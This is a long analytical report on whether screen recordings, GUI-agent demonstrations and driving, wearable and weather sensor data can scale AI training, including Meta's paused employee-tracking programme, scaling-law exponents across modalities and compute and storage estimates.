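Annotating demonstrations is expensive because someone has to describe the task in each recording. In *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn from recordings without those descriptions. They cut 18,000 recorded tasks into 320,000 transitions, each consisting of a screenshot, an action and the next screenshot. They trained the model to name the action given both screenshots, and to generate the next screenshot given the first one and the action. The second exercise trains a simple world model of the software.

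They then trained the model on recordings with instructions and compared it with a model that had not been trained on the transitions. The table shows the average scores on AgentNetBench.

| Recordings with instructions | Without transition training | With transition training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 on Windows and Mac | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| 5,000 on Ubuntu | 56.9% | 63.1% |
| 18,000 on Windows and Mac | 67.1% | 69.5% |

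With transition training, 2,000 recordings paired with written instructions worked as well as 18,000 did without it. The transitions came from the same 18,000 recordings, so a developer would need to write fewer instructions but would still have to record people working.

The largest gain, 6.2 points, was on a test that uses Windows and Mac screens, probably because the model trained on Ubuntu recordings had otherwise seen few such screens during its computer-use training. On two tests of phone use, the gains were less than one point. Liu and colleagues also report that scores rose steadily as they added transitions, which is encouraging, although their whole collection is small compared with the video available online.

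### How this compares with other ways of improving agents

Annotated demonstrations seem to improve accuracy on individual steps much more per token than tutorials do. In Lu and colleagues' study, 8 billion tokens consisting mostly of demonstrations raised the AgentNetBench score from 38.5% to 64.1%, and adding 26 billion tokens of tutorial data raised it by another 5.2 points. The demonstrations were added first, though, and the first gains are usually the easiest. The tutorials added more on whole tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, with a limit of 50 steps per task, the demonstrations added 4.8 points and the tutorials a further 6.5.

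A larger general model also helps an agent get individual steps right. Liu and colleagues list AgentNetBench scores of 48.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 64.8% for the version with 32 billion. That difference of about 17 points is larger than the gain from the tutorials on the same test, but smaller than the gain from the demonstrations. Their highest score is 79.1%, for OpenCUA-32B, an open model trained on annotated demonstrations, while OpenAI's 2025 computer-using agent scored 73.1%. These comparisons are rough, because Lu and colleagues measured the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 38.5%, almost ten points lower.

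These results all come from 2025 models or small research models, so they can't show how much recordings would add to the leading agents of late 2026. Those agents may already have learned most of what a tutorial teaches, for example through reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Outsiders can't tell how much screen recording the agents' training data already includes.

### Eleven million hours of screen video

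The largest test of the idea so far is FDM-1, a model introduced in February 2026 by Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up. The company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes training an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings from contractors, about 20 times as much as Baker and colleagues used. That model then labelled an 11-million-hour collection of screen video, and FDM-1 trained on part of it.

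The labelling method fills in the most obvious actions first and uses them to work out the others. This helps with a command such as copy, which often leaves no visible trace until the person pastes something. FDM-1 predicts the next keypress or mouse movement from video at 30 frames a second. It didn't start from a language model and doesn't write out its reasoning.

FDM-1's video encoder fits about 100 minutes of video into a million tokens, or roughly 167 tokens a second. At that rate, the collection comes to about 6.6 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of Qwen3's training text. Screen video on this scale could add substantially to a training set but couldn't replace text.

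In Standard Intelligence's internal tests, machine-labelled video produced better results than contractor recordings on mouse tasks such as hitting targets and operating menus. Typing and verbal tasks improved more slowly with machine-labelled video than with contractor recordings, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. This is a serious weakness for office work, much of which consists of reading and typing.

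FDM-1's demonstrations include shaping a gear in design software and finding a bug in a mock banking app. It could also steer a car through a web interface after training on less than an hour of driving data, so some of what it had learned before carried over to a different task. But the company reports no score on a standard test such as OSWorld-Verified and doesn't measure whether the model can finish ordinary office jobs.

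Standard Intelligence, announcing $75 million in new funding in *A Brief Fundraising Update*, says that compute rather than data now limits progress in computer use. That may be true of mouse control, but the company's own tests suggest that accurate labels for typing are still scarce.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

An employer can log its workers' keystrokes instead of inferring them. It can also record work that never appears in public videos. Ten thousand people working full-time would produce about 20 million hours of recordings a year, almost twice Standard Intelligence's collection.

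Meta began such a programme, the Model Capability Initiative, in April 2026. Roytburg (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the programme would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots from the work computers of employees in the United States. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that he expected AI agents to eventually do most of the work while people direct them and check the results.

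Meta's immediate goal was more modest. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement saying that AI models were already good at research and coding but still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Keystroke logs are well suited to teaching shortcuts, which inverse dynamics often misses, but less obviously suited to teaching the judgement that Bosworth's plan would require.

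Bosworth told staff they couldn't opt out on their work laptops. Staff worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some also feared they were training their own replacements. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme, and in June Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

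Later in June, Meta paused the programme because sensitive data from it had become accessible to the company's entire workforce (Quartz, 2026). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that the exposure covered 45,000 data tables, which included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

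The programme was still suspended in September. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed, but hasn't said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. The programme therefore provides no evidence that recording staff improves AI, but it does show that collecting such recordings can quickly become a liability.

Privacy is hard to protect by filtering the recordings, because confidential material appears during ordinary tasks. Software might remove a password from a keystroke log but leave a screenshot of a customer's medical form. Data about workers also tends to be shared. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers found 121 instances of workplace monitoring tools sending workers' data to outside companies. Those tools weren't collecting data for AI training, but a training programme would hold similar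 records in far more detail.

### Reasons that never reach the screen

A recording may show an accountant changing a figure from 40,000 to 45,000 without showing that a colleague had just phoned with a correction. An agent that copies the keystrokes learns how to edit the cell but not when the figure needs changing.

Lu and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-5 reconstruct the reason for each action from the screens before and after it and a transcript of what the presenter said within about a minute of it. Tutorials are the easiest case, since presenters often explain what they are doing, while few people narrate an ordinary day's work. Because the input included the result of each action, GPT-5 could also produce a sensible-sounding reason for a mistake.

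How much this matters depends on the job. A recording shows nearly everything an agent needs to copy an address from an email into a form, but it may miss the reasoning that matters most in deciding whether to approve a loan. Recordings should therefore help most with routine work in software that an agent doesn't know well, such as a company's internal tools. These studies measured gains in operating computers, and none tested whether the recordings also improved a model's reasoning on text.

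The way people work at a computer isn't always the best one for an agent to copy. Someone might spend an afternoon correcting 5,000 spreadsheet rows by hand, while an agent that can program could do it with a short script.

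## Do driving, wearable and scientific sensor data scale in the same way?

Models trained on driving logs, watch readings or weather records get better at their own tasks as researchers add data, parameters and compute, but they improve at different rates and reach different limits. No published study seems to have tested whether any of this data improves a model's language or general reasoning.

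### Driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes models trained on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each example gave the model five seconds of simplified history rather than camera images. This history consisted of the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, direction and speed of nearby road users. The model then predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users as a sequence of tokens, so training works much as it does for a language model, with small movements in place of words.

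The researchers trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets. They fitted this formula to the best loss at each budget:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the training compute, a and b are fitted constants (b is negative), and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Leaving out L∞ gave a clearly worse fit, because the gains were already shrinking at the largest amounts of compute. Some of the remaining loss may come from real unpredictability, since a driver at a junction can turn either way. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect much of it comes from limited data, simplified inputs and overlap between training examples.

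For driving, the optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.63, and the optimal number of examples as compute to the power 0.44. For text, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two grew roughly equally, with exponents of about 0.5. The driving exponents have margins of error of 0.08 and 0.06, so an equal split falls just outside them.

Driving and language differ much more clearly in model size. At the same compute, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model and trains on correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many hours of it to see rare situations, and because driving probably takes less stored knowledge than language. They didn't test either explanation.

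### Whether better prediction meant better driving

A model can predict traffic well and still drive badly, because its small errors put it in situations that the human drivers never got into. To test this, the researchers briefly trained their models to follow a route and let them drive in 30-second simulations. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

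Failures fell as pretraining compute rose, following a curve like the one for loss. So in this simulator, lower prediction error brought better driving. Earlier studies had often found no such link, but they compared models of different designs, while this study changed only the scale. The largest compute budget was only a little over 100 times the smallest, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too narrow a range to establish a scaling law. The failure count also partly measures how closely the car imitates a person, and their report doesn't include results from real roads.

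The researchers tested transfer only within driving, from other road users to the Waymo car. Models that had never trained on the car's own movements could still predict them reasonably well, and ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two or three miles of recordings of the car's own driving. This is encouraging for learning to drive from passive recordings, although the same Waymo cars made all the observations.

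### Wearables

Google has published a series of scaling studies on data from watches. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Large Sensor Model (LSM), which was trained on up to 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people. Each training example was a grid of 26 signals, including heart rate, movement and skin temperature, recorded over 300 minutes. The model learned to fill in the 80% of each grid that was hidden from it. Loss again followed a power law in compute plus a constant.

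With models of around 100 million parameters, the gains slowed after about 100,000 hours of data and had nearly stopped by 10 million. Going up to 40 million hours added very little, so the main results used 6.6 million. The researchers offered three explanations: filling in gaps may be too limited a task, five-hour windows may be too short to be challenging, and the data may not have been clean or varied enough.

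Later results suggest that the plateau had more to do with this set-up than with wearable data in general. *LSM-2* (2025) used day-long recordings and learned directly from data with gaps, whereas LSM needed software to fill the gaps with estimates first. It also trained on 40 million hours, and scaled better than LSM.

The next model, SensorFM, was trained on 2 billion hours of wearable data from 5 million people. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its performance has "yet to saturate". (The paper also describes the data as more than a trillion minutes, but 2 billion hours is 120 billion minutes.) When trained on all the data, the 100-million-parameter model had a 31% lower loss than the 100,000-parameter one, or about 12% lower for each tenfold increase in size.

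When the researchers increased data and model size together, average performance on 35 health prediction tasks rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase. This trend is based on only four models, and each further gain of that size would take ten times as much data as the last. Still, useful gains continued well past the point where LSM had levelled off.

SensorFM was tested on 35 tasks covering heart disease, metabolism, sleep, mental health and lifestyle, and it beat models built on hand-designed features on 34 of them. A model that uses only demographic details, such as a person's age, is a harder comparison, and SensorFM beat it on 24 of 30 tasks. Some of the other six are risk scores that doctors calculate partly from age, so it isn't surprising that watch data adds little there. All the data came from Fitbit and Pixel watches, and the model may need further training to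 work with other brands.

### Wearable data and language models

*SensorLM* (2025), one of Google's projects connecting wearable data to language, paired 59.7 million hours of recordings with written descriptions. Google Research reports that the model got better at recognising activities it hadn't specifically trained on with more data, larger models and more compute. But this tests only how well the model interprets sensor data. Software wrote the descriptions from the recordings, so they are unlikely to teach a model much about anything else.

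The second project used SensorFM as a tool for a language model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote health summaries for 31 people, either from basic information and daily watch statistics alone or with SensorFM's predictions added. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the summaries with predictions higher on measures including relevance, personalisation and safety. These ratings didn't differ significantly from those for summaries based on the people's true health data, although a study of 31 people could easily miss a small difference.

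This is probably a valuable practical gain, but Gemini didn't train on the watch data. It wrote better summaries because it had more information about each person, so the result doesn't show that sensor data makes a language model better at reasoning.

There is clearer evidence that language models can help models trained on sensor data. Narayanswamy and colleagues had language models write and refine the code that turns SensorFM's output into specific health predictions. The resulting programs beat a simple standard method on 28 of the 35 tasks, and more capable language models wrote better programs on average.

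### Weather

Weather is the best-documented scientific case, and it shows what happens when the data runs out. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (2026), Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues trained models to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. They used about 333,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2016, taken from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. Each snapshot gives 71 variables, such as temperature and wind, at about a million points around the globe.

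The researchers trained models of 0.7 million to 457 million parameters with 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power 0.584, and the optimal number of training samples as compute to the power 0.431. The table compares these exponents with those for other kinds of data. The text row uses Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, and the image row uses Tong and colleagues' exponents.

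| Training data | Growth in model size for ten times the compute | Growth in data for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Driving | 4.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Weather | 3.8 times | 2.7 times |
| Images | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |

The best balance between model size and data varies among types of data other than text. For driving and weather, model size should grow faster than data, while for images, data should grow faster than model size. The table leaves out wearables because Google increased SensorFM's data and model size tenfold together, so the results don't show which balance is best.

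At the top of the fitted range, a weather model with 204 million parameters beat the leading physics-based forecast for 2020 and matched GraphCast, one of the best AI weather models. Training took about six hours on 32 chips.

Subramanian and colleagues then used their fit to choose two larger runs, with 3 × 10^20 and 2.25 × 10^21 FLOP. Both models stopped improving before they reached the predicted loss. The first had gone through the data about 6 times and the second about 14 times. The most likely cause is overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't help with new ones. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the gap between training and test performance in the larger model, but its loss remained above the prediction.

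More compute can't fix the shortage of weather data, and the record of past weather gets longer only as time passes. Finer grids or additional measurements would add detail more quickly. This result also matters for text, because a scaling law fitted well over three orders of magnitude and then failed once training had to repeat too much of its data.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about data in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*. They fitted L = αD^−β to five existing weather models, where L is the squared error and D is the total amount of data processed. The exponent β ranged from 0.34 to 0.51, depending on the model's design, so ten times the data cut this error by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. These exponents aren't comparable with the lower ones for text, because this formula uses squared error and has no minimum loss.

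Yu and colleagues recommend spending extra compute on more training data before larger models. They also found that wide networks performed better than deep ones, whereas Subramanian and colleagues slightly preferred deep ones. The difference in scale may explain both disagreements. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the ETH Zurich group used at most about 10^18 FLOP and less than one pass through the data, so its models never ran out of new data.

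Both groups tested their models only on weather. The models take in and produce only maps of the atmosphere, so they couldn't have been tested directly on language.

### Whether protein and medical data are too scarce

In 2024 Epoch AI judged that protein sequences and medical data were valuable but unlikely to expand the total stock of training data significantly, because most genetic data is repetitive. Removing the duplicates still leaves tens of trillions of tokens, about as many as the largest published text training sets contain. They would add substantially to a model's training data if it learned as much from a token of DNA as from a token of text, but nobody has shown that it does.

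Epoch AI's explanation covers only biological sequences and gives no count for medical data such as scans or watch readings, but a rough estimate is possible for wearables. LSM processed its recordings in patches of 50 values. In the same format, SensorFM's 2 billion hours would come to about 60 billion patches, or 0.2% of the number of tokens in Qwen3's training text. A year of continuous readings from a billion people, however, would come to about 270 trillion patches, close to the estimated stock of public text. *SensorFM* (Liu and McDuff, 2026) cites estimates that billions of wearable devices are in use, so a billion people isn't an absurd figure.

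However, most of those readings would show people sleeping, sitting and walking much as they did the day before. They are also private, and different companies hold them in different formats. For wearables, access and repetition therefore seem to be bigger obstacles than the amount of data the devices could record. There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of medical or biological data, so it's unclear whether Epoch AI's judgement still holds.

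### Why this is not yet a new way to scale general models

These studies used very little compute compared with general models. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 18,000 times as much as the largest weather run. A curve that holds for models of 100 million parameters may not hold for models thousands of times larger, and the weather curve stopped holding well below that size.

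Even if the scaling curve for driving held, it would only show that larger driving models predict traffic better. The models in these studies were trained on sensor data separately, and most were not trained on any text, so the studies can't show whether the same data would help a general model.

The best driving models are small, which is another reason for doubt. If a model with 100 million parameters can learn most of what is in the data, a model with a trillion parameters may learn little more from it. This could change with richer inputs. Waymo's models received a list of road users instead of camera footage, and Google's watches stored averages for each minute because keeping the raw signals would have used too much battery and memory. Raw recordings would contain far more for a large model to learn from, but also far more noise.

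## How much compute would scaling on video and sensor data take?

Training once on a year of recordings from a million workers would take roughly 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP for a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token. Where it falls in that range depends on how many tokens represent each second of video. The lower figure is about the size of the largest training runs of 2026, and the higher one should be feasible by about 2028. No company has anywhere near that many recordings, so recordings are scarcer than compute for most developers.

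This estimate assumes a fixed model size. Developers also have to decide how to split extra compute between a larger model and more data, and recent studies differ on the best split for images, audio and text.

### How researchers find the best split

The usual approach is the IsoFLOP method, which compares models of different sizes trained with equal compute:

1. Choose a compute budget, C.
2. Train models of several sizes, N, and give each one D = C/6N tokens, so that they all use the whole budget. With 10^21 FLOP, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 167 billion tokens and one with 10 billion gets 17 billion.
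3. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of N. The smallest models lack capacity and the largest see too little data, so the points form a U shape. The bottom of the U is the best size for that budget.
4. Repeat this for other budgets.
5. Plot the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute, and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent a in N ∝ C^a. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the exponent b in D ∝ C^b is 1 − a.

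If the exponents for model size (a) and data (b) are both 0.5, model size and data should grow equally as compute increases. Otherwise, extra compute should go mostly into whichever has the higher exponent.

Tong et al. and Wu et al. used this method. Khandelwal et al. instead fitted the formula with a size penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β. At each value of N × D, the sum of the two penalties is lowest when N is proportional to (N × D)^a, where a = β/(α + β). Their audio fit has α = 0.32 and β = 0.52, so a is 0.62. Model size should therefore grow faster than the amount of audio as the budget increases, because extra audio shrinks the data penalty faster than extra parameters shrink the size penalty. Shukor et al. fitted the same kind of formula and used it to search for the best split between parameters and data at each budget.

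The table shows their results, along with one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for text.

| Study | Type of model | What the loss measures | Model-size exponent (a) | Data exponent (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Dense | Text | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
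| Tong and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Images | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Audio | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Text | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Words that accompany images | 0.62–0.69 | 0.31–0.38 |
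| Shukor and colleagues | Dense | Words, with and without images | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts | Words, with and without images | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Small differences in these exponents greatly change how much data is needed when compute increases a lot. With a thousand times the compute, Tong and colleagues' exponent for images in dense models implies 78 times as much data, while Wu and colleagues' exponent for text implies only 11 times as much.

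### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement about vision comes from measuring different things. Tong and colleagues measured how well a model removes noise from images. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how well it predicts image symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and their average includes the words in captions. Wu and colleagues measured only how well it predicts words, using images as context. Shukor and colleagues did the same, so it isn't surprising that their dense models scale much like text models.

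But estimates of the data exponent for text also vary across studies, from 0.35 to 0.59. This spread is more than twice the 0.10 gap between text and images in Tong and colleagues' dense models, so comparing modalities within one study is safer than comparing numbers across studies.

Wu and colleagues' results favour larger models unusually strongly, and their training set-up may be one reason. Engineers usually begin training with a warm-up, in which they gradually raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Wu and colleagues used a warm-up of 2,000 steps for every model, or about 17 billion tokens. Under the usual rule for text, their smallest model, with 71 million parameters, would need only about 1.4 billion tokens in total. At a small compute budget, a smaller model trains on more tokens than a larger one, so it gets further past the warm-up. This advantage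 disappears at larger budgets, so the best model size would seem to grow faster with compute than it really does. Shukor and colleagues shortened the warm-up for small runs.

Wu and colleagues also didn't count the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, their smallest model would have 64 million of these, almost as many as the 71 million they counted. These parameters make up a much smaller share of larger models, so leaving them out exaggerates how fast the best model size grows. Both explanations are inferences from the published settings, and nobody has tested them by repeating the fits.

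Mixture-of-experts models produced both the highest and the lowest model-size exponents in the table, so that design doesn't explain the disagreement. Whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones also seems unimportant here. In Khandelwal and colleagues' larger models, the total is always a little over three times the active number, so switching between them would barely change the exponents.

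The audio result is also unsettled. SODA, an earlier study of dense audio models, found exponents of 0.37 for model size and 0.58 for data, roughly the reverse of what Khandelwal and colleagues found. They suggest the difference comes from using mixture-of-experts models and cleaner recordings, which hold more information per token.

None of the four studies fitted a scaling law to video. Tong and colleagues tested their models on captioned still images, and Khandelwal and colleagues left long video to future work. Consecutive frames look alike, so a model probably learns less from a video token than from a token of a new image. If so, the best balance would shift further towards data, but this effect still needs measuring.

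### Why vision's demand for data could grow 51 times faster

When text and images share one model, the same N has to serve both. Tong and colleagues calculated how much more data the images would then need as the model grows. Since N ∝ C^a, the compute for which a given model size is optimal grows as N^(1/a). Substituting this into D ∝ C^b gives:

D ∝ N^(b/a)

For images in dense models, b/a is 0.63/0.37, or 1.70. For text, it is 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. The ratio of optimal image data to optimal text data therefore grows as N^0.57, where 0.57 is the difference between the two exponents. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies this ratio by 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 51.

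With the mixture-of-experts exponents, b/a is 1.78 for images and 1.44 for text, so the ratio grows as N^0.34, or about tenfold from 1 billion to 1 trillion active parameters. Tong and colleagues present this as an advantage of mixture-of-experts models, which they say harmonise the requirements of the two modalities.

However, the gap narrows because the model needs more text, not because it needs fewer images. Suppose that a model with 1 billion active parameters does best with 20 billion tokens of each. The exponents then give these amounts for a model with 1 trillion:

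| Type of model | Optimal text | Optimal image data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 48 trillion tokens | 2,600 trillion tokens |
| Mixture-of-experts | 420 trillion tokens | 4,300 trillion tokens |

The starting point of 20 billion tokens is an assumption borrowed from the usual rule for text. Still, the comparison shows that mixture-of-experts models are a poor solution for a developer running out of text. The 420 trillion tokens in the second row are more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all usable public text.

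The 51-fold figure is also sensitive to the fit. Raising the image data exponent from 0.63 to 0.65 gives about 150-fold, and lowering it to 0.61 gives about 20-fold. Tong and colleagues' runs went up to about 10^21 FLOP, while one pass over 2,600 trillion tokens with a 1-trillion-parameter model would take 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. Extrapolating over those seven orders of magnitude requires a more precise exponent than the runs can provide.

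Separate models for text and images would reduce the problem. If each had equal compute, the optimal ratio of image data to text data would grow only fourfold for a millionfold increase in compute (as C^0.10). A shared model needs much more image data because it is larger than the best model for images alone. Tong and colleagues conclude that developers of a shared model must either train it too little on images or use too much compute on text.

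That dilemma matters only to a developer who wants the lowest possible loss on both. Someone who adds video to improve language has no reason to train in the way that is best for predicting pictures. In an example from Khandelwal and colleagues, a developer wants to train a model with 29 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and values text, images and audio equally. Their formula recommends using only 9.7 trillion of the 15 trillion text tokens available and repeating 1 trillion image tokens 2.6 times. A developer who cared mainly about text would be unlikely to leave a third of the available text unused.

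Sharing a model between types of data also reduces the capacity available for each. In Khandelwal and colleagues' fit, a model trained on a mixture that is only a tenth text performs on text as if it had 66% of its parameters. Restoring the lost capacity would take a model about 1.5 times as large, and so about 1.5 times the compute for the same data.

### A million workers for a year

A million people working 2,000 hours each would produce 2 billion hours of recordings, or 7.2 trillion seconds. That is about 160 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per second, or about 1,800 trillion at 256. Under the 6ND rule, one training pass through a model with 1 trillion active parameters takes 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

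The table compares this with two ways of choosing the model size to suit the data. The first uses the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. The second uses Tong and colleagues' exponents for images in dense models, with the same assumed starting point as before.

| Tokens per second | Total tokens | FLOP with 1 trillion parameters | FLOP under the text rule | FLOP with the image exponents |
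|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 160 trillion | 9.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 100 | 720 trillion | 4.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 256 | 1,800 trillion | 1.1 × 10^28 | 1.0 × 10^30 | 9.1 × 10^27 |

For the same recordings at 256 tokens a second, the text rule gives a model size of 92 trillion parameters and the image exponents give about 800 billion, so the compute differs by a factor of more than 100. The disagreement about exponents therefore affects the compute estimate more than the choice of tokenizer, which changes the compute for one pass about twelvefold.

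The text rule probably doesn't apply to recordings of work, because they are so repetitive. A model doesn't need 92 trillion parameters to learn routine tasks such as filling in forms. The driving and watch models in earlier studies got good results with about 100 million parameters, although their inputs were much simpler than video.

### How this compares with the largest training runs

The largest training run with a known size is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. One pass over the million workers' recordings would take about twice Grok 4's compute at 22 tokens a second, and about 22 times Grok 4's compute at 256 tokens a second. The leading developers don't disclose the compute used to train their 2026 models, but an informal estimate based on their hardware puts the largest at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

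Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Each run takes about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so 20 take about 4 × 10^26. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that monthly capacity by the end of 2026, which would let it finish the lower-compute version of the pass in about a month and the higher-compute version in roughly a year. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to finish the higher-compute version in less than two and a half months.

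### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI projected that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that compute would keep growing about fourfold a year from that starting point, then checked whether power, chips, data or communication delays would prevent that growth.

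| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data, including images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays within the training system | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. A run using 5,000 times as much compute would need only about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long.

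The range for data is calculated as if every token were text, so the supportable compute grows with the square of the data. With Tong and colleagues' exponents for images, compute should grow only as the data to the power 1.59. Fifty times the data would then support about 500 times the compute instead of 2,500 times. The upper end of 2 × 10^32 is therefore too high if most of the extra data is video and video scales like their images.

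Training compute has since grown somewhat faster than the report assumed. Epoch AI now estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and says the trend appears set to continue through 2030. Six years of growth at that rate from Llama 3.1 405B's training compute would give about 6 × 10^29 FLOP, three times the original projection.

The projection may be too high. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The informal hardware estimate doesn't reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP until 2031. But the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued from the Wisconsin site's expected level, one site could do about 9 × 10^28 FLOP a month by mid-2030, enough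 to finish the projected run in a little over two months. The original figure still looks reasonable as a central estimate.

A run of that size could include the million workers' recordings if the model had 1 trillion active parameters, since one pass at 256 tokens a second would use about 6% of the compute. But under the text rule, a run that large would use a model with about 41 trillion parameters. One pass over the recordings with that model would take 4 × 10^28 FLOP at 22 tokens a second and 4.5 × 10^29 at 256, and the latter is more than twice the run's total compute.

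### What video and robot models have used so far

Published figures for video and robot models are far below these budgets. The table shows some of the estimates that Epoch AI has collected.

| Model | Type | Year | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | Image recognition | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| OpenVLA | Robot control | 2024 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Movie Gen Video (Meta) | Video generation | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
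| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Language and images | 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Language, images and speech | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

Movie Gen Video used about 1/300 as much compute as Grok 4, and OpenVLA used less than 1/4,000 as much. Newer video generators such as Veo 3 and Seedance 2.5 may have used much more, but there don't seem to be any figures for them. Epoch AI finds the compute of such models hard to estimate. When a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI can often infer its compute from its test scores. Image and video models have no standard tests, so Epoch AI relies on measures such as which outputs users prefer.

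The low figures don't show that video models have reached a limit. A robot has to choose its movements quickly, which favours a small model, and recordings of robots are scarce. For video generators, the gap suggests there is room for much larger training runs, although the extra compute might improve only video quality.

### Turning the video into tokens

A model with a separate vision encoder has to run every frame through it. Shukor and colleagues count this as 6 operations per encoder parameter per visual token, added to the usual 6ND. That count is right if the encoder is also being trained. A frozen encoder, such as the one Tong and colleagues use, only has to process the images, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token.

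Running the encoder adds very little to the compute needed to train a very large model. Tong and colleagues' encoder has about 400 million parameters, so running it over all 1,800 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.01% of the compute needed to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters. In their own experiments, where the main model uses 1.5 billion parameters per token, the encoder adds about 9% to the compute for each visual token. None of these figures include the compute needed to read and decompress the video files.

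### Storing the recordings

Storing video costs relatively little. At 0.2 megabytes a second, 2 billion hours of high-definition video would fill about 1.4 million terabytes. Storing that much would cost about $14 million a month, at an assumed monthly price of $10 per terabyte. By comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion.

A developer could avoid running the encoder repeatedly by storing its output, but the output can take more space than the compressed video. If each frame has 256 tokens and each token is a list of 1,000 two-byte numbers, storing one frame per second takes about half a megabyte per second, more than twice as much as the video. At the lowest rate of 22 two-byte tokens, or 44 bytes, per second, the whole year would fit in about 320 terabytes, but nearly all the detail would be lost.

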